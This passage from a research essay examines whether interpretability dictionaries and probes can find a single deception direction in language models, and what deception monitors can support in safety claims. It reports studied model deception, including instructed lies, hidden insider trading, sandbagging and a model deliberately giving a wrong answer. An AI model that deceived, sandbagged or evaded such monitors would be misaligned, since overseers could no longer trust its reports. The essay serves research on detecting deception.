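A cosine of 0.5 between some pairs of directions doesn't mean that all kinds of deception have something in common. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have a cosine of 0.5 between neighbours, but −0.5 between the first and the last. A probe for the first kind could then score lies of the third kind lower than honest statements.

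Several kinds of evidence could favour one description:

- If individual deceptive answers mostly lie along u or along v, with few in between, that favours separate features. Independent variation along s and c favours a shared direction and a contrast.
- Some lies might vary along s alone, as numerical comparisons did for truth.
- If there is a general direction like g, the average of ten kinds should have a cosine of about 0.67 with an eleventh. If the kinds have nothing in common, it should be close to zero.

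The plain cosine is also a poor guide to whether a detector will transfer. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variation in transfer between datasets. A version weighted by the covariance of the test data, Σ, explained 98%:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two directions' scores for the same answers. For the directions here, the correlation is 0.5 if answers vary equally along s and c. It rises to 0.93 if the variance along s is nine times that along c, and falls to −0.5 if the variance along c is nine times that along s. The same two directions can therefore produce very similar scores on one dataset and negatively correlated scores on another.

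### White lies, malicious lies and omissions

Huan and colleagues extracted two directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for malicious versus white lies and another for lies of commission, which state something false, versus lies of omission, which leave out something important. To find them, they compared activations on pairs of prompts that differed in the kind of lie and used principal component analysis.

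They then prompted the model to tell each kind of lie while steering it. Steering against the requested kind reduced white lies from 34% of answers to 9%, malicious lies from 56% to 5%, commission from 75% to 6% and omission from 96% to 13%. Steering towards the requested kind had smaller effects, raising the rates to 44%, 71%, 95% and 98%. In one example, a user had baked a bad cake and the prompt asked for a malicious lie. Steering towards omission produced the reply "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?"

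These results show that researchers can control the kind of lie, but not whether the kinds share a deception direction. Huan and colleagues assumed that the two kinds in each pair are opposites. If white lies have the direction s + c and malicious lies s − c, where s is the shared part, subtracting one from the other cancels s, however large it is. The remaining direction might not be specific to lying. For example, white and malicious lies could differ mostly in how kind or cruel their language is. Steering honest praise and honest criticism with the same direction would help test this.

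### Features that need several dimensions

Deception might also be a single feature that needs more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are independent or never active together. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. If the points filled the circle evenly, it would look the same from every angle, so neither independence nor sparsity could single out one axis.

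The truth plane is reducible under this definition in two ways. If plain and negated statements are equally common, and t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equal in length, then t_G and t_P split the plane into independent parts. Under the same conditions, the directions for plain and negated statements split it into parts that are never active together. A plane can therefore be reducible without having a unique pair of axes.

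Engels and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder tends to spread many latents over an irreducible plane because this makes the code sparser. Two latents could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active, so it is sparser to have many latents that each cover a small part. These latents have similar directions, so the researchers found the circles by grouping similar dictionary columns.

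Representations can be arranged in a circle without every point on it having a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the model represents seven separate states rather than a continuous cycle.

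Concealing, fabricating and bluffing could be separate states whose directions lie in one plane. There would then be three meaningful directions in only two dimensions, and a dictionary with one latent for each state would describe them better than a general deception direction and a contrast between kinds. Cosines between the average directions don't show whether any answers fall between them, so researchers would have to examine individual answers, including mixtures such as a half-truth with one invented detail.

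## Can intervening on the model show which direction it uses?

Several directions can describe the same activation vectors equally well, but the model's later layers may use only some of them. Researchers can test this by changing an activation vector and seeing what happens to the output, which psychologists can't do with a factor score. Whether this identifies a single deception direction depends on what they change and what they measure.

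### Features of the text and features of the model

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder only on activation vectors, and part of the structure in those vectors comes from the text. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums, x = Dz, because each passage involves only a few words and topics. If the layer multiplies them by a random matrix, the directions change but the codes z stay the same, as they do when the residual stream is rotated. An autoencoder could therefore find meaningful latents in an untrained network.

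In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage had activated that latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smaller models.

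But latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* argued that this explains why the random models scored similarly, because "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of label to get right. One of them quoted a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights, which also produced many single-token latents. Anthropic couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Their result is strong evidence against relying on average label scores, but much weaker evidence against dictionaries.

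A latent that responds to the word "lied" could therefore come from the text alone. A latent that activates when a model playing a slug says "I am a snail" would be much harder to explain this way, because nothing in random weights would mark that sentence as false.

A trained model's activations can also contain structure that the model doesn't use, as Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). In one of their examples, ten neurons each compute a simple function of a number x, and the next layer combines them into an approximation of x². The next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, but the activations also vary in other directions as a by-product of the calculation. An autoencoder trained on these activations can't determine which direction the next layer uses.

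A post by the researcher StefanHex, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, applies the idea to deception. Suppose an autoencoder trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent for strategic deception. The model might instead be using a feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games might just happen to lie along one direction. A monitor on the latent would then miss deception that the power dynamics feature produced in other settings.

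A dictionary that divides concepts differently from the model can still be useful if its latents cover every case of the concept a researcher wants to detect. For example, if everything red is either a square or a circle, a researcher can detect red by adding together the latents for red squares and red circles. But researchers who want to monitor deception can't list every case of it in advance.

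### Deception without a deception direction

The model may not use a direction at all. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that models need not represent everything they compute as directions. He accepts that they represent many concepts this way, but questions the stronger hypothesis that such directions describe the whole computation and that each has a meaning people can understand on its own.

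Smith contrasts explicit representations with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit ones. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search many moves deep favours it. The program must record its choice somewhere, but the reasons for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium's reactions together promote its reproduction, although it contains no representation of that goal. Smith lists deceptiveness among the properties that a model might have only tacitly. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis *is* wrong.

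The argument shows that failing to find a deception feature needn't mean the dictionary was too small, though it doesn't show that deception is tacit in any actual model. Successful steering wouldn't rule out tacit deception, because researchers might make a tacitly deceptive model lie more by strengthening something else, such as its aim to win.

### Training dictionaries on the computation

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training the dictionary on what the model does with its activations. The transcoders in Lim and colleagues' study of secrecy are one example. Another is the end-to-end autoencoder, which puts its reconstruction x̂ back into the language model and minimises

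difference between the next-token predictions from x and from x̂ + sparsity penalty

Dan Braun and colleagues, who developed this method in 2024, found that it preserved more of the model's performance than a standard autoencoder while using fewer active latents. If later layers ignore a direction, reconstructing it badly doesn't increase the training loss, so training doesn't favor using latents to represent it. The method therefore addresses the example of x².

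It doesn't remove the rotational freedom among the directions that the model does use. A rotated dictionary with matching codes produces the same x̂ and so the same predictions. The choice between them still depends on the sparsity penalty, so narrower latents can still replace a general deception latent. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend methods of this kind but doubt that the standard version of any of them can handle all their examples.

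The model's weights also provide evidence about which directions it uses. The output of a neuron that computes the larger of zero and w · x depends only on the component of x along w. If some neurons respond to the concealing direction and others to the fabricating direction, the layer would be simpler to describe using those two directions than using a general factor and a contrast. StefanHex proposes a test based on this idea, which checks whether anyone can distinguish five real latents from five invented directions with similar properties using the model alone, without the dataset.

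### What one successful intervention shows

Suppose that researchers measure how likely a model is to lie and call this score s(x). Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the score by approximately

s(x + v) − s(x) ≈ g · v

where g lists how sensitive the score is to each entry of x. If n is any vector perpendicular to g, then v and v + n have the same effect. With 4,096 entries, the choice of n has 4,095 dimensions of freedom. Different prompts have different sensitivities, so testing many of them narrows the choice, but only if those sensitivities point in different directions.

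*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this freedom is large in practice. For five traits in two models, adding perpendicular components to a steering vector left its effect on behaviour essentially unchanged across varied prompts. The paper concludes that steering works but doesn't identify a single direction for a concept. It leaves open whether requiring sparsity or independence would narrow the set of possible directions.

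Researchers can learn more by both adding and removing a direction. The table shows what to expect if directions A and B are both absent during honest answers and both present during lies.

| What makes the model lie | Add A to an honest run | Remove A from a lying run |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Model lies | Model stops lying |
| Either A or B | Model lies | Model still lies |
| A and B together | Model stays honest | Model stops lying |
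| B alone | Model stays honest | Model still lies |

If adding A makes the model lie, A is sufficient in the tested conditions, but B may be sufficient too. If removing A stops the model from lying, A was necessary for those lies, but B may have been necessary as well. Even a direction that passes both tests isn't unique, because A + n can pass them too.

### A direction that detects lies but doesn't control them

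The last row of the table could explain a result in *Rift*. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear probes separated role-play lies from honest answers almost perfectly. The paper then took the average difference between the activations for lies and for honest answers and subtracted it while the model was lying. This did not restore the truth for any of the eight facts tested.

Adding the direction to honest runs removed the correct word from all eight answers, but the replacements included "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, which are not plausible lies. When success required a specific, plausible false answer, the score was again zero out of eight.

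*Rift* concludes that deception is readable but not writable, and contrasts the failed steering with an average AUC of 0.93 for detecting lies across model families. But that AUC came from the probes based on shared reference examples, not from the vector that the paper subtracted. Eight facts are also too few to rule out a modest effect. If the true success rate were 30%, all eight attempts would still fail about 6% of the time.

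The direction may also have contained something besides deception. Every lie came from a role-play prompt, so the average difference would include whatever the model represents about fiction, which would fit the odd answers. But a direction from a bluffing game did no better. The model could still attend to the instruction to lie earlier in the prompt, so the deception might have had a second source, as in the table's second row.

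A good detector can also be a poor steering direction for a geometric reason, which StefanHex explains in a separate post. Suppose that deception points along (1, 0) and fiction along (0.71, 0.71). A probe that has to ignore fiction will point along (0.71, −0.71), perpendicular to the fiction direction. Adding the probe's direction to the activations adds 1.41 units of deception but also removes 1 unit of fiction.

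Other results also count against a general rule that deception can't be steered. Luikham greatly reduced instructed fabrication in a much larger model by subtracting a difference-of-means direction. In *Rift* itself, steering a version of GPT-2 that had been trained to lie raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

### Several directions for refusal

Refusal is the clearest example of several directions controlling one behaviour. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction was enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues then found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each direction in a set controlled refusal, and so did sums of them with positive weights.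 Two research groups could therefore each report a "refusal direction" that passes both the adding and the removing test, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could weaken another in later layers, because those layers mix them nonlinearly. They therefore counted directions as independent only if removing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer they examined. Several directions met this stricter definition, and removing more of them together had a larger effect.

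This is good evidence against a single refusal mechanism, but the number of mechanisms is uncertain. The researchers searched for directions that would produce the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. A search for effective directions can also find ones that the model rarely uses. The researchers partly addressed this problem by showing that changing the prompt alone could reduce activity along one of the directions.

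If deception works like refusal, a direction that reliably makes a model lie would tell us little about how many others there are.

### Interventions on whole dictionaries

Testing a complete dictionary by intervention has a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that transfers selected latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. In Gemma-2-2B, a normally trained dictionary scored 0.72, while one whose columns had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.73.

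"Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which leaves more room for learning than it seems. A column could combine 0.8 of its random direction with 0.6 of a true feature's direction, giving it a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed random columns, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions helped, but a dictionary could score fairly well without them. One reason may be that the test involves learning which of 73,728 latents to transfer, and a suitable selection can approximate many directions.

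### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even complete knowledge of a network may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both procedures give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

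Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits (subsets of a network's connections) could each reproduce the network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also tested whether a network followed a given procedure by matching the procedure's intermediate steps to parts of the network, changing those parts, and checking whether the output changed as it should if the network followed that procedure. Several procedures passed, and the same procedure could match different parts of one network.

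A model might deceive by working out the truth and then deciding whether to reverse it, or by choosing whichever answer serves the goal. Only the first procedure needs a step for deceiving. The second could still give the same results in every test that the researchers have run, much as Thomson's bonds produce a general factor without a general cause. Larger networks may permit fewer or more such alternatives, but passing a causal test doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

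### Changing the conditions

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the conditions in a way that affects some factors more than others. Raymond Cattell proposed this for psychology in 1944 and called it "parallel proportional profiles". He reasoned that if a factor is a real cause, circumstances that strengthen or weaken it should change all its loadings in the same proportion.

Suppose that the psychologist studying deception tests a second group, whose members have to hand over their records. This halves the spread of the concealing factor, so its variance falls from 1 to 0.25, and leaves the fabricating factor alone. In the original units, the concealing factor's loadings fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. The covariances between the measures become:

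| Measures | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Two concealing measures | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Two fabricating measures | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The general factor and the contrast fitted the first group perfectly. Suppose they are still uncorrelated in the second group, with variances a and b. The covariance between the two concealing measures should then equal the covariance between the two fabricating ones, because both are 0.50a + 0.18b. But the actual covariances are 0.20 and 0.65. To keep the general factor, the psychologist would have to say that handing over records made it correlate with the contrast at 0.6.

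For any two factors with new variances d₁ and d₂, turning the axes by an angle θ creates a covariance between them of

(d₁ − d₂) sin θ cos θ

apart from its sign. It is zero only if the variances are equal or the axes have turned by a multiple of 90 degrees, which merely swaps the factors or flips their signs. If handing over records had halved the spread of both factors, the second group would have provided no information about the rotation.

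The method replaces Thurstone's preference for zeros with an assumption that the factors are uncorrelated in both groups. We can't test this assumption with only two groups, because the table contains six numbers and the model has six unknowns (four loadings and two new variances), so some pair of uncorrelated factors will always fit. A third group adds three numbers but only two unknowns, which makes the assumption testable. In Squires and Ravikumar's terms, the extra groups add requirements that most rotated codes can't meet.

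Richard Harshman developed a more general method, PARAFAC, in 1970. It uses measurements of the same people under several conditions:

xᵢⱼₖ = fᵢ₁λⱼ₁cₖ₁ + … + fᵢₘλⱼₘcₖₘ

Here xᵢⱼₖ is person i's score on measure j in condition k. The person's factor scores f and the measures' loadings λ stay fixed across conditions, while c gives the strength of each factor in each condition. The factors are identifiable, even if they are correlated, when no factor's scores or loadings are a combination of the others' and no two factors change in the same proportions across the conditions. This requires the strong assumption that each condition multiplies everyone's score on a factor by the same number.

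### Learning from changes in concepts

Shruti Joshi and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to language models in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. They took pairs of texts that differed in a few unknown concepts and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between their activation vectors. Whatever the two texts share cancels out, so the autoencoder's code has to be sparse only in the concepts that changed, however many the texts contain. Joshi and colleagues proved that this method can identify the directions for single concepts if different pairs vary enough in which concepts change. They also steered single concepts in experiments with vectors from Llama 3.1.

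Deception shows why the variety matters. Suppose that g is a general deception direction, and that c and f are whatever is specific to concealing and to fabricating. The available differences are

- honest to concealing: g + c
- honest to fabricating: g + f
- concealing to fabricating: f − c

If each kind of lie always contains the same mixture, we can add any vector w to g and subtract it from both c and f without changing any of the three differences. Setting w = −g removes the general direction. A preference for sparse codes favours this version, because going from honest to concealing then changes one entry instead of two. So even perfectly matched pairs of honest and deceptive answers wouldn't show whether a general deception feature exists.

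### A matching experiment on deception

To find out, researchers would have to change the strength of g relative to c and f. They might do this by varying how much the model gains if the user believes something false, without telling it to lie. At each level, they would collect honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts and subtract the average activations for the honest answers from the average for the deceptive ones. Without this subtraction, they might measure only how the model represents the stakes.

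Suppose the concealing and fabricating differences have a cosine of 0.5, and higher stakes strengthen only the general part. Both differences then grow along g, so their increases have a cosine of 1. If the model instead has two separate features, each difference grows along its own direction, and the increases have a cosine of 0.5.

A cosine near 1 would be good evidence for a shared component. A cosine of 0.5 would be ambiguous, because it would also appear if higher stakes strengthened the general and specific parts in the same proportion. In that case, researchers would need another manipulation, such as making it harder to invent a story without making it harder to leave something out.

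Researchers would need to test each manipulation at three or more levels to check that the changes are proportional. They would also need a kind of lie that they hadn't used to find the shared direction. If the direction is real, it should predict how that new kind of lie changes with the stakes. They could then remove the direction while the model lies and compare the result with removing other directions that detect the same lies equally well. Parallel increases alone could still come from something that accompanies deception, such as the model trying to win, so the honest answers used for comparison would need to come from prompts where the model had just as much to gain.

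## What can a safety claim rest on if the dictionary is not unique?

A company that monitors its models today has to make safety claims without knowing whether the models have a unique deception feature, but some of those claims don't require one.

| Claim | What has to be true | Must latents match the model's features? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our detector catches most lies of this kind." | Its score separates lies from honest answers in cases like those in deployment | No |
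| "Our audit found these suspicious patterns." | Some latents lead auditors to patterns that they can confirm | No |
| "The model lied because its deception feature was active." | The latent matches a feature that the model uses to lie | Yes, for that latent |
| "No deception latent was active, so the model was honest." | Every form of deception has a latent, the labels are correct and the codes are stable | Yes, for every form of deception |

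The last claim is the hardest to support. Latents labelled as deception have stayed inactive during lies, and two training runs often differ in which latents are active on a token.

A company could instead measure how often its latents miss a lie. Suppose that 1% of answers are deceptive, and that at least one deception latent is active on 60% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones. If no latent is active, the probability of deception is

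(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

so the lack of an alarm reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.4%. If the latents caught 99% of lies, it would fall to 0.01%. This turns the claim into one about a detector, which doesn't need a unique dictionary but holds only for the kinds of deception in the test.

### Quantities that don't depend on the dictionary

A linear detector multiplies the activation vector x by a list of weights w. Any dictionary splits x into Dz + e, where e is the part it fails to reconstruct, so

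w · x = z₁(w · d₁) + … + zₘ(w · dₘ) + w · e

Another dictionary would divide the detector's total score differently without changing it. For example, the vector (2, 2) from earlier has two equally sparse codes, and a detector with weights (1, 0.5) gives it a score of 3. That score splits into 2 + 1 with the concealing and fabricating latents and into 1.67 + 1.33 with the other two, so it is the same whether or not the concealing latent is active.

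Adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect whichever dictionary researchers use, even if they found the vector with a dictionary. But the number of active latents depends on the dictionary, and so does the share of a score that researchers credit to each latent.

The weights w depend on the training examples, but the company can write them down and test them, and replacing the dictionary later won't affect the result.

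Researchers can also train a detector on the code. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a common method, which picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a linear classifier on only those. This detector does depend on the dictionary and ignores e, so it needs some other advantage to be worth using.

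### Dictionaries against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they had looked for such an advantage and found none. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals). They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to focus on the essential concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the whole vector.

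The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A plain probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions did worse than one trained on the original vectors, by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and 0.002 on familiar ones, so the reconstructions had lost useful information.

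The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, citing this and other negative results. But the dictionary had helped the team clean its data. One latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this imbalance probably helped the plain probe too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not have performed best. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He thought a fairer test would let people read the labels and exclude latents that look irrelevant. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, answered that such a large performance gap suggested the dictionary had failed to capture the right concept, either because dictionaries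 work badly or because harmful intent isn't a concept the model represents.

A commenter developed the second possibility by suggesting that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the researchers' labels. A dictionary that included this concept would describe the model correctly but predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested testing instead whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as refusals. This is a good defence of dictionaries as descriptions of a model, but a company needs to detect deception as people define it.

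*SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules out such a mismatch by using artificial data with known features. Plain probes still did better than the best dictionary design, so dictionaries themselves cause at least part of the gap. The table includes this result and three other comparisons. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structures. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) tested whether activations show that a model recognises a name. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained detectors on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and tested them on four other sets of lies.

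| Test | Measure | Plain probe | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with known features | F1 | 0.974 | about 0.88 |
| Protein helices | F1 | 0.85 | 0.73 (best latent) |
| Protein strands | F1 | 0.82 | 0.51 (best latent) |
| Known and unknown names, Qwen3.6-27B | AUROC | 0.887 | 0.814 (best latent) |
| Four sets of lies, Gemma-2-27B (average) | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.48 (probe on latents) |

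The difference for names could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap. In the main part of the protein model, a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the plain probe's score. The information was still in the code, but no single latent contained all of it.

On the four sets of lies, both methods averaged no better than guessing. The training examples mattered much more than the choice between vectors and codes. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive and trained probes on the activations at that point. These probes averaged about 0.5 when trained on the original examples and 0.77 when trained on half of each test set.

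The largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), covered 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples or wrong labels. Adding dictionary-based classifiers to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that positive results elsewhere needn't conflict with these, because the studies used different classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens.

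In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran a test close to the one Marks wanted, but with principal components instead of latents. Their probe, trained on role-play lies by Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that hid insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then had a language model read the examples at both ends of each of 100 components and judge which would carry over to other settings. Training on the 19 it rated best raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662, while training on the 19 with the most variance did much worse.

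So interpreting directions can improve a detector even if those directions aren't the model's own features. The probe can use any direction in the space that the 19 components span, so rotating the components within that space wouldn't change the probe. But the language model judged each component separately, so different axes might have led to a different space.

### Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

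Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the negative results concern tasks where researchers name a concept, then try to detect it or steer with it. Dictionaries have done better when researchers don't know in advance which concepts to look for. In one study, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers confirmed this with interventions.

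Latents don't have to be reliable to suggest concepts. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the latent. If the latent missed half the cases, they would find this out when they checked, whereas a monitor that relied on the latent would miss those cases.

An auditor could compare transcripts in which a model hid a mistake with transcripts in which it reported one, list the latents that differ most, and read the passages that activate them. A second dictionary that differs from the first is useful here because it can supply leads that the first one missed. But an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty unless the auditors know how often their method finds planted problems.

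Dictionaries aren't clearly the best tool for audits either. Kantamneni and Engels's team found misleading patterns in datasets just as well with simpler methods as with dictionaries. Marks mentions that searching text by meaning also worked well in an exercise where teams audited a model.

### Why deception detectors are hard to test

Researchers can build a deception detector without a unique dictionary, but they need correctly labelled examples to test it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that they lack such examples for strategic deception, because the labels depend on the model's beliefs and goals.

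A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, we could see whether it behaves differently when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly change what a model's listener knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but a single transcript doesn't provide that evidence.

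Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise, so it may have believed this. After prompts from an honesty benchmark, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly again when told to stop role-playing.

In another test, a user told Gemma 3 27B that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A benchmark that checked only the letter would label this a lie, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

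Wrong labels can make the wrong detector score higher. Suppose 70 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are role-play and 30 are strategic deception. A detector that catches all the role-play and nothing else would flag 70 of them, while a perfect detector of strategic deception would flag 30.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also examine ways around the problem. Researchers can label an answer as deceptive when the model writes down a plan to deceive, but a detector that matches these labels may be responding to the written plan. They can train a model to hold a known belief, but they then have to check that the training worked. Observing agents that take actions is more promising, because an action can contradict what the agent says. Even then, the agent may have learned a habit that happens to mislead people.

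Because the choice of examples matters, a company should say which kinds of deception its detector covers. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing probes to match the specific threats an organisation faces.

### Testing a construct without a right answer

Psychologists also have to test measures of things they can't observe directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validation, in which researchers predict how a measure should relate to other measures and respond to changes in conditions, then test those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of predicted relationships a nomological network. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) describes validation as continued testing that doesn't end with a certificate.

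A deception score should rise when the model would gain from the user holding a false belief and fall when the user already knows the truth. It should stay low when the model makes an honest mistake or openly declines to reveal a password. Researchers can test these predictions on any score, whether it comes from a latent or a probe.

Such tests can show that a label is wrong. *ALIGNS* (2025) compares questionnaire items with a large network of existing psychological measures. Of 14 items from a scale for "grit" in sport, it matched 11 to goal attainment and three to other things, such as obsessive engagement.

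In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a systematic check, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. According to *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), measures of the same trait should correlate clearly across methods. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even ones that use the same method.

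Suppose researchers find one latent for deception and one for secrecy in each of two dictionaries, A and B, and record the activations of all four latents on the same answers. The table shows two invented sets of correlations.

| Pair of latents | Supports a deception construct | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in A, deception in B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Secrecy in A, secrecy in B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
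| Deception in A, secrecy in A | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Deception in B, secrecy in B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Deception in A, secrecy in B | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Secrecy in A, deception in B | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In the first set, latents with the same label correlate most strongly. In the second, latents from the same dictionary correlate most strongly, perhaps because both latents in A respond to spy stories and both in B respond to legal disputes. If all six correlations were about 0.7, the dictionaries would agree with each other but wouldn't distinguish deception from secrecy.

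Measures with the same label can disagree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two methods to measure psychological traits in online posts, and measures of the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, but changing a measure's scale or starting point doesn't change its correlations. The two methods probably measured different things under the same names.

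Even the supportive pattern can show only that two dictionaries detect something in common, not which rotation of the axes describes it best. Suppose we standardise the activations and replace each dictionary's two latents with their sum, "hiding things in general", and their difference, "deceiving rather than keeping secrets". With the first set of correlations, the sums correlate at 0.70 across dictionaries and the differences at 0.63, while no sum correlates with any difference at more than 0.03. This new pair passes Campbell and Fiske's test more clearly than the original pair.

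Two dictionaries trained the same way on the same model are similar methods, so they may share the same mistakes. A better second method would not use activations. It could, for example, compare what an agent reports with what it did.

### The model's own units, or a useful approximation?

Some researchers still want to find the model's own units. The interpretability researcher agarriga argues in the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that this is the only way to fully understand how language models think, and expects better engineering to help. Peng and colleagues offer the best evidence that such units exist, since many of their latents persist as dictionaries grow. They compare these latents to words for things like "knee" and "river", which nearly all human languages have.

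The strongest argument for this realist aim is that tests cover only the kinds of deception somebody thought to include. If researchers knew all of a model's features and how it used them, they could work out what it would do in situations nobody had tested. The last claim in the first table, that a model was honest because no deception latent was active, depends on having something close to this knowledge.

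Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists, and think a decent approximation may be enough to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They also argue that if dictionaries were leading towards such ambitious uses, they should already make something new possible. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague understanding should be useful now. The best argument for judging dictionaries by their usefulness is that researchers can check whether a tool helps, but have no list of a model's features to compare a dictionary with.

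For now, the pragmatic approach lets a company make more safety claims that it can defend. But plain probes need labelled examples, and Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when researchers have no data that isolate the behaviour they want to catch. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so a probe trained on those answers can't tell them apart, but a dictionary might have a latent for each.

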